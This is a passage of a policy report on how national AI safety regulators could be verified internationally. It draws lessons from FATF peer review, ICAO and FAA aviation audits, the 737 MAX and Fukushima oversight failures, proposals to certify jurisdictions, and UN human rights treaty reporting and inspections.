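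Charities suffer too. Banks may refuse to send aid money to a listed country, and some governments have used rules against terrorist financing to restrict organisations they dislike. In response, the FATF has told countries that controls on charities must be proportionate to the risk. In June 2026 it also changed its recommendation on terrorism sanctions to protect humanitarian aid. These changes are meant to make banks more careful and discriminating, but the lists put pressure on governments because banks react indiscriminately. If banks followed the FATF's advice precisely, grey-listing would do less harm and probably produce fewer reforms.

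### The case for copying the FATF

In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI systems for its members, proposes the FATF as a model for AI. The paper addresses the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in May 2023. The process produced principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and China does not take part in it. The FATF also began as a G7 project, but its members now include China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. Shankar suggests that a small group can set rules quickly and admit others later.

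He also points to the national agencies that analyse reports of suspicious transactions. The FATF encouraged countries to create them along similar lines, and by cooperating, the agencies put general recommendations into daily practice. AI safety institutes could play the same role, and regional bodies could adapt global standards to local risks.

Shankar concedes that critics think the FATF has too many requirements and responds too slowly to new methods of crime. Slow responses would be a more serious problem in AI, where the technology and the ways to misuse it change faster. He also accepts that the FATF's lists do not transfer easily to AI. Assessors would first need something to rate before peer review could begin.

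### State A on both scales

An immediate outcome for AI safety would have to describe a result of the regulator's work that assessors can observe. "Developers find dangerous capabilities before release and deal with them" is closer to what the FATF rates than "AI in State A is safe", which assessors could not observe because no examiner can yet certify a model as safe.

Suppose State A has passed a law imposing the two duties it promised, testing before release and reporting incidents within 15 days. Its regulator can demand records and impose fines. Two developers have released five models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An independent body tested all five, but one developer then altered two of its models before release. The regulator has received three incident reports, all from the same company, and has never opened an investigation. Assessors using the FATF's scales might score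 State A as follows.

| Scale | What the assessors rate | What they find | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance | Duty to have models tested before release | Binding, but the law does not define release | Largely compliant |
| Technical compliance | Duty to report serious incidents | Binding, but the law does not define a serious incident | Partially compliant |
| Technical compliance | Powers of the regulator | Full power to demand records and impose fines | Compliant |
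| Effectiveness | The regulator knows of every model above the threshold | It relies on what developers declare | Moderate |
| Effectiveness | Dangerous capabilities come to light and developers deal with them before release | Five tests, but two models changed afterwards | Moderate |
| Effectiveness | Serious incidents reach the regulator and lead to corrections | One developer has never reported, and nobody asked why | Low |
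| Effectiveness | Penalties deter developers from breaking the rules | No investigation and no penalty | Low |

State A does well on two of its three laws but on none of its four outcomes. Its government could publish only the top of the table.

The last rating is open to challenge. Assessors know that money laundering happens in every large economy, so a country with few prosecutions is almost certainly missing crimes. State A, however, may have no penalties because its developers have broken no rules. It would still score badly under the FATF's burden of proof, which seems unfair. An AI version could avoid this by rating how well a regulator looks for violations instead of how many it finds. State A would earn a better score if its regulator had picked released models without warning, compared them with the tested versions and kept the results, even if every model had matched.

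Another difficulty is that State A has only two developers and five models, so one altered model could shift a rating. A national banking system produces thousands of inspections and suspicious transaction reports, enough for assessors to see patterns. In State A, assessors would have to examine individual cases closely, which is when trade secrets are most likely to come up.

### Who the peers would be

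Every FATF member has banks, police and a financial supervisor, so each can supply assessors who have done the work they are judging. Members also assess one another, so a Canadian expert who treats Singapore unfairly knows that Canada will be assessed too.

Few states have frontier developers. A review of the United States or China would therefore rely either on experts from the other country, whom the host would suspect of spying, or on experts from states that have never supervised a frontier developer and may never undergo a comparable review.

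The shortage is less severe than it looks, because much of a FATF evaluation concerns regulation in general. Someone who has supervised drug companies or airlines can tell whether a regulator inspects, follows up complaints and has enough staff. Only two of the seven items in State A's table, those on models and their dangerous capabilities, require deep knowledge of AI. Government testing institutes in several countries employ people with that knowledge, and a team of six could include two of them. The host could redact technical details, as the FATF already allows.

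States would find it harder to agree on who sits on the team. FATF rules give the state under review no say in who assesses it, and it is difficult to imagine the United States or China accepting that for their leading AI companies. A peer review body can also lose an important member when relations break down. Russia's FATF membership has been suspended since February 2023 (FATF, 2026).

### Whether the timetable could work

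A six-year cycle is far too slow for rules on frontier models, and the FATF's actual intervals have been longer. Canada, Singapore and the United States all received their 2026 reports ten years after their previous ones. Publication and follow-up also take time. Latvia's report was published 15 months after the assessors' visit in November 2024, according to eucrim, a European criminal law journal. Bosnia and Herzegovina joined the grey list 18 months after its report was adopted.

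Ten years between reviews may be tolerable in finance, where a country's practices change slowly. Mothership (2026) reported that Singapore improved between 2016 and 2026, to seven outcomes rated substantial and four moderate, even though the standards had become stricter. In AI, a developer can train and release several models between an assessor's visit and the published report. Ratings of State A's laws might stay accurate for a year or two, but ratings of how it handled five particular models would be out of date by the time anyone read them.

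The reviews could be much more frequent, because a team with only two developers and one regulator to examine would not need to meet 700 people. It could visit every year, publish within weeks, and return early if State A changed its law or a serious incident occurred. Even on this schedule, peer review would be too slow to stop the release of an untested model, but it can show whether the regulator would have stopped it.

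### Who would punish a listed state

The FATF's lists work because banks everywhere depend on access to the same financial system and fear penalties for misusing it. A company that buys AI services has no similar reason to care how well the seller's government supervises the seller, because the buyer pays no fine if the regulator is negligent.

Shankar suggests that other countries could restrict a listed state's access to advanced AI systems, or to the cloud computing that runs them, but notes that the G7 would first have to align its policies on AI and data protection. The threat would be serious for a country that imports its AI but would barely affect the United States, which supplies much of the technology, and China is building its own supply. Such a list would therefore do the least harm to the states whose safety measures matter most, and those states also have the most to gain from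 cheating. A proposal to certify jurisdictions, modelled on aviation and shipping, faces a similar problem of leverage.

Restricting what a listed state can sell would put more pressure on it. Importing countries could require extra tests for any model developed there, just as banks run extra checks on payments from a black-listed country. Developers in State A would then lose sales because their regulator was weak, and like the banks in Morse's account, they would have a reason to lobby for a stronger one. This would work only if the importers formed a large enough market and accepted slower access to some of the best models. Banks seldom have to accept a comparable loss when they drop a small country.

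## Audits of national regulators in aviation, shipping and nuclear power

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. Its auditors judge whether a state licenses and inspects its airlines properly, but do not inspect the airlines themselves. Aviation regulators can shut out a badly supervised country's airlines more easily than AI importers could shut out its AI, because an airline needs permission from every country it flies to.

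### How ICAO scores a regulator

ICAO divides safety oversight into eight "critical elements". Five concern what a regulator needs before it can work: a law, detailed regulations, an organisation, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three concern the work itself, which consists of licensing, surveillance of licence holders and the resolution of safety problems. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains that auditors between 2022 and 2024 used a standard list of 790 "protocol questions", each tied to one element. They marked every question that applied to the state as satisfactory or not satisfactory. The state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is

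satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A state with 700 applicable questions and 560 satisfactory answers scores 80 percent. If auditors cannot obtain enough evidence that the state complies, they mark the answer unsatisfactory, so the burden of proof falls on the state, as in FATF evaluations. The fixed list makes states easy to compare. But every question counts equally, so a missing training record can lower a state's score as much as a failure to inspect its largest airline. ICAO partly corrects for this by calculating separate scores for the most urgent questions and for the three practical elements.

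The results show the same gap between law and practice that the FATF found. At the end of 2024, states averaged 78 percent on aviation legislation, 63 percent on surveillance and 57 percent on resolving safety problems. In western and central Africa, the legislation score rose from 68 to 83 percent in ten years, while the score for resolving safety problems rose only from 29 to 36 percent.

ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" for the worst weaknesses. This means that the state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports or air traffic services properly. ICAO (2025) counted eleven new concerns in three years. Eight of these and one from 2018 were still open at the end of 2024, in six states including Russia, Ecuador and Zimbabwe. A concern is a judgement on the regulator, and ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* says that it does not necessarily mean that any airline is unsafe.

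States can delay an audit, and their requests delayed ten planned activities in those three years. ICAO's revised manual therefore provides for an escalating response, which can start with a compulsory request for information and end with a finding of a significant safety concern. An AI verifier could copy this rule so that refusing to be examined counts against the state.

Scores can also change a great deal between audits. Of 89 repeat audits in ICAO's ten-year data, 50 produced a higher score, by 21 points on average, and 39 a lower one, by 15 points on average. The average change in either direction was about 18 points. The falls suggest that ICAO does not simply reward states for taking part, but changes this large make an old score a poor guide to a regulator's present condition.

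It is harder to establish whether the audits save lives. Since 1999 there have been far fewer fatal accidents than ICAO would expect if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level of the previous 25 years. ICAO attributes part of the difference to better technology and other safety measures, and its comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the audits.

### Turning a finding into lost market access

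ICAO cannot stop anyone from flying, so it depends heavily on national regulators to enforce its standards, above all the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has run its own assessments of foreign regulators since 1992. Its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) reports that the first assessments found two-thirds of the regulators deficient.

The FAA normally assesses a country when one of its airlines applies to fly to the United States, or to carry passengers under an American airline's flight code. FAA staff visit the country's regulator and examine a sample of its records. They usually visit an airline too, but only to check how the regulator deals with it, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*. If they find deficiencies, they brief the regulator, hand over written findings and hold a final discussion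 at least 15 days later. If the regulator has still not corrected the deficiencies by then, the FAA gives it a Category 2 rating, which means it does not meet ICAO standards.

The penalty falls on the airlines. When the FAA downgraded Costa Rica, its airlines could keep their existing American routes but not start new ones, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. American airlines also may not put their codes on a Category 2 country's flights. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean states that share one regulator in Category 2 as of April 2025. A well-run airline loses business when its government supervises badly, so it has a reason to press for reform. The United States can impose this penalty under its own law, without other countries' agreement.

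The FAA also said in 2024 that its assessment of a foreign regulator is no longer reliable once regular contact with that regulator ends, and that an old Category 1 rating might give travellers "a false sense of safety". It proposed dropping inactive countries from the list after two years instead of four.

Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits whether member states apply its rules but has no power to enforce them. Other governments use its findings, and their ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short. Detention also finally made tanker owners comply with the oil pollution rules. Aircraft and ships have a known nationality and must arrive at places where officials can stop them. An AI model, however, reaches its users over a network, often as one component of another company's product.

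### The American regulator and the 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed less than five months later. In both accidents, which together killed 346 people, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The FAA had certified the aircraft partly through Boeing's own employees. It has delegated work to companies in various forms since 1956. According to the US transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2015), the FAA created the current system in 2005 and applied it to all such companies from November 2009. The system lets an approved manufacturer determine on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. Delegation means the regulator doesn't need to match the expertise of every company it supervises, but it leaves the company's staff judging their employer's product.

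In September 2020, the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee published the results of an 18-month investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors the staff identified, including production pressure, a culture of concealment at Boeing, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

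ICAO had rated the same regulator highly. In 2007, in its last audit before the crashes, it gave the United States 91 percent, when the global average was 56 percent. Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008) quotes the FAA's acting head as saying that the audit "validates our systems approach to safety".

The 2007 auditors could not have caught decisions about an aircraft that Boeing launched in 2011, and the new delegation system was not yet fully in force when they visited. But ICAO did not audit the United States again until July 2024, and the old score stood throughout the development of the 737 MAX, its certification and both crashes. The score changed from 91.13 to 90.9 percent in 2020, the year of the House report, probably because ICAO revised its list of questions. ICAO chooses whom to audit partly by past results, so a high score may have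 helped to delay the next visit.

More frequent audits might not have been enough. ICAO's standards require a regulator to supervise the people to whom it delegates work, and an auditor can check that the FAA has a procedure for this and keeps inspection records. But the procedure and records would not necessarily reveal that a manager had given in to a company on a particular design.

The 2024 audit of the United States shows roughly how closely ICAO can examine a regulator. AVweb's *ICAO Launches Probe Of U.S. Aviation Safety Infrastructure* reported that it involved 12 auditors from ten countries. In ICAO's *USOAP Audit of the United States*, American officials say the auditors spent nine working days on site, after a year and a half of preparation that included mock audits and a search for weaknesses to fix in advance. If all 790 audit questions applied, each auditor had to settle about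 seven a day. The system under review included 1,420 approved manufacturers and 74 organisations with delegated powers. According to The Air Current, the auditors found no significant safety concern, while lawmakers and safety professionals were criticising the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

The inspector general had noticed part of the problem before the crashes, and recommended in 2015 that the FAA improve its staffing and its oversight of delegation. A foreign verifier could learn a good deal from such domestic watchdogs, where they exist and can publish freely. The verifier could also trace a few decisions from start to finish. In State A, it would pick one released model, ask the regulator's technical staff what they had recommended, and compare their answer with what the managers approved.

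### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers states peer reviews of their nuclear regulators through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service. Governments invite the review teams, whose recommendations are not binding. In June 2007, a team of foreign regulators and IAEA staff examined Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, less than four years before the Fukushima accident of March 2011.

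The team credited Japan with a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety but noticed weaknesses in the regulatory structure. The safety agency shared its work with a separate Nuclear Safety Commission, and the team wanted the government to clarify each body's role. The agency also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team judged it effectively independent of the ministry's energy department but suggested that the law could express this more clearly.

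By contrast, the Japanese parliament's independent investigation commission blamed the Fukushima accident in July 2012 on collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant. The safety agency knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this, but gave the company no specific instructions.

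So people inside the regulator already knew the most important fact when the foreign experts arrived. The experts saw that the regulator's place in government was awkward but accepted that it was independent in practice, which the commission later found it was not. Japan was also free not to act on the team's suggestions. The safety agency was still part of the ministry when the tsunami struck. By the time of the IAEA's next such mission to Japan, in January 2016, the government had abolished the agency and created a new regulator.

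The parliamentary commission had legal powers to summon witnesses and obtain documents, and it knew which accident it had to explain. A visiting team has no such powers and no particular accident to explain, but it can choose a serious known hazard and ask what the regulator told the company to do about it. The regulator would find it harder to answer that question just by describing how it is organised.

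### A proposal to certify jurisdictions for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed plan for applying this model to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, while each state's regulator would supervise its companies. The scheme would exclude military and intelligence systems built under a state's direct authority.

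The organisation would first set minimum standards for national regulation. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a certified state would have to require three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anyone developing or releasing a model above a threshold such as 10^24 operations | Tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware; have the risks evaluated; protect the model against copying and misuse |
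| Company | Firms that train models above a set amount of compute | Show that systems are secure and that the firm has followed earlier rules |
| Data centre | Operators with more than about 1,000 advanced chips | Account for all chips bought; refuse unlicensed customers; report frontier training and high-risk uses |

The licences support one another, because a developer without its own licence should be unable to use a large data centre. The example thresholds leave a gap, however. A data centre just under the 1,000-chip limit, with the chips from the earlier example of a 10^26 training run, could perform 10^24 operations in about a month. It would need eight years to reach 10^26, so the gap matters much less for the largest models.

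The organisation would then assess whether each state had adopted the standards and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect this review to measure results, much as the FATF does with its immediate outcomes. The organisation might also track the ownership and location of specialised AI chips, which would give the assessors some information that did not come from the regulator.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a scheme that would penalize uncertified states through trade restrictions. Participating states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to it. In the basic version, each state chooses whether to impose these restrictions, while in the strong version it must write them into its own law before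 it can be certified.

This condition addresses an old weakness of international agreements. Punishing a violator usually hurts the punishing government too, so each government would prefer that another did it. Under the strong version, the restrictions apply automatically unless governments take political action to avoid enforcing them. But a strong agreement is harder to start, and Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a major market could set off a chain of exits.

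States could also ask the organisation to monitor companies, while keeping the power to impose penalties themselves. This would spare smaller countries the cost of building an expert agency, and a certificate based on outside monitoring might be more convincing than one based on the state's own. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared nuclear inspections to the regular inspection of a lift. A notice that the building's owner had inspected the lift would carry less weight than one from an outside inspector.

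The scheme would appeal to the United States or China mainly because it keeps foreign inspectors away from their developers. Domestic regulators would learn the companies' secrets and pass on only what certification required. They could also react to a violation faster than a body that had to refer it to the UN Security Council. Smaller states would gain protection from unsafe imports and some influence over the standards.

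### Objections to certification

The firewall would also protect a captured regulator from detection. The FAA and Japan's safety agency both had laws, staff and formal powers, and foreign reviewers rated them well. Measuring results would help only if they revealed the weakness before a disaster, and American airlines had gone years without a major crash when the 737 MAX entered service. Optional monitoring does little to solve this problem. Trager and colleagues expect the states with the most advanced companies to monitor those companies themselves, so international staff would look directly at companies mainly in countries where the danger is smaller.

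A version of the scheme could be harder to cheat if a government accepted outside monitoring as a condition of trade. Trager and colleagues consider this, but warn that it would be controversial and might make ordinary certification less valuable. A milder alternative would let the certifier interview the regulator's engineers privately and select a few company files at random, with trade secrets redacted.

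Secrecy creates difficulties even when the regulator is honest. Suppose a company finds an algorithm that makes training ten times more efficient. The organisation should lower its compute threshold, but explaining why would reveal the discovery to competitors and foreign governments. Trager and colleagues suggest confidential briefings for a few trusted officials, as the IAEA arranged for national intelligence, or letting a state recommend a standard without giving its reasons. They accept that neither would fully solve the problem.

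Because there are so few frontier states, it is unclear who should control the organisation. The leading states may stay out if states without frontier developers set the rules, but if the leading states set them, they will be certifying themselves. One proposed compromise is to copy the IAEA's board, which reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. But nuclear powers share an interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, while the leading AI states are competing with one another, and some may see certification as a chance to learn about a rival's companies.

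Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization agreements let states restrict trade to protect life and health or their essential security, and favour technical rules that follow international standards. A state may still have to show that a restriction is necessary, which depends on how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much trade it blocks, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a well-designed scheme would probably meet this requirement. A country under restrictions could argue that importers should test its models instead. That argument would be weak as long as tests cannot establish that a model is safe, but would become stronger as testing improves.

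The ban would be harder to apply in practice. A customs officer can identify an aircraft's nationality but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design a car part. Trager and colleagues concede that software is difficult to control and that export rules would have to develop further. Because most industries now use AI, banning every affected product would be enormously expensive, so importers would more likely restrict direct access to the models.

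Aviation also offers little evidence that other countries would have leverage over the largest powers. The FAA can downgrade Bangladesh with little effect on the United States, but few countries could do without American airlines. Foreign regulators did, however, ground the 737 MAX after its second crash. China acted on 11 March 2019 and the FAA on 13 March. Governments that would never declare a great power's regulator unfit may still refuse one of that country's products, especially when they can do so quickly and reverse the decision later.

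### What others have proposed since

Trager and colleagues wanted a summit to start the process and wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months. No such organisation exists three years later. In the shorter *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could begin with a limited set of standards and use their trade policies to draw in others. Harack notes that this would not require a treaty.

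Later work has paid more attention to what happens at the companies being regulated. The 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, for example, examines direct methods of verification alongside certification. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (November 2026), Martin and Kelly argued that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. A certifier with access to such audits could compare them with the regulator's account of the same company.

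## State reporting: the evidence from the human rights treaty bodies

The United Nations human rights treaties rely mainly on governments to report on themselves. A committee of independent experts, called a treaty body, then questions each government in public. This method is cheaper than that of FATF assessors and aviation auditors, who travel to a regulator and read its files. Nine of the ten treaty bodies review reports.

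The treaty bodies' work on torture is the most useful for AI, and researchers have studied it closely. Torture is hard to detect, and even a well-meaning government does not fully control every police officer who might commit it.

### The reporting cycle

Under the Convention against Torture, a state must submit its first report within a year of joining and another at least every four years, as Creamer and Simmons explain in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019). These reports cover laws, allegations, investigations and prosecutions. Argentina's 2002 report, for example, broke down disciplinary investigations by province and outcome.

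Civil society organisations can send the committee their own accounts, known as shadow reports, which add to the government's version or contradict it. The committee sends the government written questions, called a list of issues, a practice some treaty bodies introduced in the early 1990s (United Nations, 2010). Under a newer "simplified" procedure, the committee sends its questions first, and the government's answers serve as its report. This makes it harder for a government to write only about its successes.

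A government delegation then answers questions in a public meeting. Afterwards the committee publishes its concluding observations, which acknowledge progress, identify problems and recommend reforms. Finally, the committee picks a few priority recommendations for follow-up and sets a date for the state's reply. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty on civil and political rights, grades these replies from A (largely satisfactory) to E (the state's action contradicts or rejects the recommendation), and gives a D to states that don't reply.

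No committee can force a state to report, attend its review or carry out a recommendation. Some can investigate inside a country, but only if its government agrees. A committee can review a state that never reports, but this happened only once in 2024 and 2025, according to a UN official at the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). Powerful states can also stay away from other UN reviews. In November 2026 the United States refused to attend its review at the Human Rights Council, where governments examine one another. CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026) reported that the meeting would move to January.

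### Late reports and cancelled meetings

Many states report late or never. At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties to the torture convention had not submitted their first report, and Somalia's was 26 years late. Another 37 were overdue with a subsequent report. Across all the treaties, Geneva Academy's *Treaty Bodies, States and NGOs Discuss the Last Report* (2020) listed 569 overdue reports and a compliance rate below 20 percent.

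A separate problem is the backlog of reports that states have submitted but no committee has reviewed. It stood at 332 reports in January 2026, according to *UN financial crisis*, by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a campaigning organisation in Geneva. The committees expected to complete about 86 reviews in 2026. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no state submitted another report. In 2023 they would have needed two years.

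A shortage of money has made the delays much worse. The UN cancelled 40 percent of the committees' meetings in 2025, which led to roughly 30 percent fewer reviews, according to a statement by 185 organisations in ISHR's *HRC63* (2026). ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) reports that cancellations reached about the same level in 2026 and postponed another 51 reviews. The Human Rights Committee lost an entire session for the second year running.

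Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) blames the UN's financial crisis on the United States and China, which also lead in frontier AI. The General Assembly changed a financial rule on 30 June 2026 to ease the shortage, but severe problems remained three weeks later, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026). An AI safety committee funded from the same budget would depend on money from the states it most needed to review.

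Slow reviews also discourage reporting. The number of reports has fallen steeply since 2019, and the UN official wondered why a state would submit one that might wait four or five years for review. If every state reported as required, the committees' current meeting time would allow them to review each state only about every 18 years on average, against a target of eight. The committee on racial discrimination now offers the simplified procedure only to states whose reports are long overdue, and states that report on time feel penalised.

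### What joining a treaty changes

The first large statistical studies compared states that had ratified human rights treaties with states that had not. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) examined 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture, genocide and fair trials. States that had ratified often behaved no better than expected, and sometimes worse. Hathaway suggested that ratification can relieve pressure on a government by letting it express a commitment it does not have to carry out.

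Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) found a similar pattern in government repression between 1976 and 1999, which they called a paradox of empty promises. Ratification alone did not improve behaviour, but countries with more links to international civil society tended to treat their people better. Treaties might therefore help indirectly by giving campaigners a standard to cite.

Such comparisons suffer from selection effects, because the states that join a treaty differ from those that stay out. A treaty that changes nothing will look effective if mostly well-behaved states join, and harmful if abusive governments join to deflect criticism. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* adds that a state decides at the same time whether to join and whether to comply. A government with strong courts may hesitate to ratify because they might hold it to its promise, while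 a government with weak courts risks little by signing.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) tried to separate the effect of ratifying a treaty from existing differences between states that ratify and states that don't. The book uses factors that influence whether a state ratifies but should not directly affect how it treats people, such as the difficulty of its ratification procedure. Simmons found improvements mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies, where people had less need of the treaty, nor stable autocracies, where they had little chance to use it. An average over all countries could easily hide that effect.

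Results for other rights are less consistent. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a later study of child health, notes that Simmons found a weak benefit of that treaty for measles vaccination but none for vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

Part of the disagreement also came from how repression was measured. Researchers usually score it from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose staff have become better at finding abuses and stricter about what counts as one. A country that improved could therefore keep the same score. When the political scientist Christopher Fariss corrected for this in 2014, the relationship between the torture convention and respect for human rights turned from negative to positive. Verifiers of AI safety measures could make the same mistake if they treated a rise in reported incidents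 as a decline in safety when developers had only become better at noticing them.

### What repeated review changes

States ratify a treaty once but report on it for decades, so Creamer and Simmons asked whether states improved as they went through more reviews. They used data on 154 parties to the torture convention from 1988 to 2014, and Fariss's corrected scores, in which 0 is the average and one unit is a standard deviation.

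The researchers first estimated how likely each state was to undergo a review in each year, given its wealth, population, institutions, past treatment of its people and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to cases that went against expectation. In a simplified version, a reviewed state with an 80 percent chance of review would count 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8), and one with a 20 percent chance would count five times. The weighting makes reviewed and unreviewed states more comparable, but only on the characteristics they measured.

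One additional review was associated with a score 0.235 higher two years later. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the leadership of the army and police. A review considered without the history of earlier ones had a smaller effect, barely distinguishable from zero. The benefit seems to come from reviewing the same problems repeatedly.

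Unmeasured differences, such as a government's sincere wish to reform, could still explain the result. If they gave reviewed states an advantage of slightly more than 0.1, less than half the estimated effect, the finding would lose significance at the usual 5 percent level. But states that had never reported began with better scores than the others, and states that reported regularly later overtook them, which would be surprising if only well-behaved states took part. The data also end before the funding crisis. The committees' chairs now fear that the gap between reviews will grow to 14 years, and a benefit that builds up through reviews every few years may largely disappear if it does.

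### How a report creates pressure at home

*The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2020) sets out four ways reporting could improve a government's conduct. Officials may come to accept the treaty's standards, they may learn how to apply them, domestic groups may use the findings to demand reform, and the committee's work may make the law more precise. The 2019 study gives the most evidence on domestic groups.

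Between 2007 and 2014, the Committee against Torture typically received more than five shadow reports for each state report, and in most years local groups wrote more of them than international organisations did. In response to Ecuador's 2009 report, for example, a local foundation for victims of violence described ill-treatment in detention that did not match the government's account, and the committee noted the discrepancy in its findings. Creamer and Simmons also searched leading newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries and found that coverage peaked in the year of a review.

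Legislators use the findings as well, though slowly. In May 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. The president sent Congress a bill that September, but it never passed the lower house. A group of deputies introduced another in 2014, citing the committee's recommendation, and it became law in November 2016. By then the Senate had dropped a clause that would have ruled out amnesties and statutes of limitations for torture.

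These cases show that committee findings reach the press and parliament, but not how much of the statistical improvement those findings account for. Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America because its fairly free press and active civil society made the mechanism plausible there.

### Which features of treaties go with results

The broadest study of treaty design gives less support to reporting. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a review that they and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The review covered 224 quantitative studies of treaties, though Hoffman told Nautilus that only about 82 gave enough detail to combine. Trade and finance treaties generally had their intended effects, but treaties on human rights, security, the environment, humanitarian crises and maritime affairs had no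 measurable effect overall.

For treaties outside trade and finance, the study compared four features that negotiators can choose: enforcement (such as financial penalties or expulsion), complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency requirements. Only treaties with enforcement showed better results.

The 2022 review and Creamer and Simmons made different comparisons, so their findings conflict less than they first appear to. The 2022 review compared treaties that provide for oversight with treaties that don't. Creamer and Simmons compared states under a single treaty, some of which had been reviewed many times and some never. Reporting could help the states that take part repeatedly without raising the average for a treaty that many parties ignore.

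The finding on enforcement also has a selection problem, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. Still, it is consistent with the argument of Downs and colleagues that deep cooperation needs the threat of punishment, and with the difference between the FATF, whose lists cost countries money, and the treaty bodies, whose findings carry no penalty.

Poirier and Hoffman found signs that treaties negotiated in larger forums had smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text to satisfy everyone. That would favour starting an AI agreement among a few states. They also found larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. If that result holds, negotiations may change how states behave before any verifier begins work.

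### Inspectors who visit places of detention

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, goes well beyond written reports by combining visits by an international subcommittee with visits by independent inspectors in each country. Both can enter places of detention, see records and interview detainees in private. The subcommittee keeps its report on a country confidential unless the government agrees to publish it or refuses to cooperate.

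The international experts rarely visit, but they can advise the national inspectors and speak to them without going through the government. The national inspectors can return to the same prison as often as they need to. The protocol therefore combines direct verification with a domestic institution separate from the one under inspection. Confidentiality also reduces the transparency-security trade-off, but it leaves the public and other states less informed.

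A visit by international experts can prompt a state to act when written recommendations have not. In 2004 the Committee against Torture recommended that Argentina create a national inspectorate, but Congress did not act for eight years. After international experts visited in 2012, a senator urged colleagues to pass the inspectorate bill quickly because the experts would come again, and Congress approved it that year.

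But a national government may not control access to every site. In 2022 the subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia because two of the country's states, New South Wales and Queensland, had blocked its access to places of detention, and it ended the visit the following year. A federal government that promised inspectors access to AI companies would need to be sure it had the power to grant it.

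A lack of money also limits these visits. The subcommittee made four in 2025, when 96 states belonged to the protocol, according to Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). At that rate, each state would receive a visit every 24 years. Even at the usual eight or nine visits a year, the wait would be about 11 years, so the national inspectors have to carry out most inspections.

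In *Does Torture Prevention Work?*, a study of 16 countries from 1984 to 2014, Carver and Handley (2016) tested whether such inspections help. They scored what the law required separately from what officials did, and often found a wide gap between the two. Safeguards in the first hours of detention, such as prompt access to a lawyer, had the strongest association with less torture when officials applied them. Prosecution of torturers came next, followed by inspection visits. Complaint procedures had no measurable effect. Much of the period predates the protocol, so the study is evidence about inspections in general rather than the protocol's design.

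The closest AI equivalent would be an inspectorate outside State A's regulator, with the right to visit a developer unannounced and question engineers in private. An international body could visit every few years to check that the inspectors had the money and freedom to work. An AI inspector would have a harder job than a prison inspector, because detecting that a developer has altered a model takes technical tests, while an overcrowded cell or an injury is visible. Neither the United States nor China has joined the torture protocol, so neither has accepted this combination of national and international inspection even for prisons.

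### What State A's report would contain

If State A submitted a report on its two duties and the facts were the same as in the FATF example, everything in the second column would be true.

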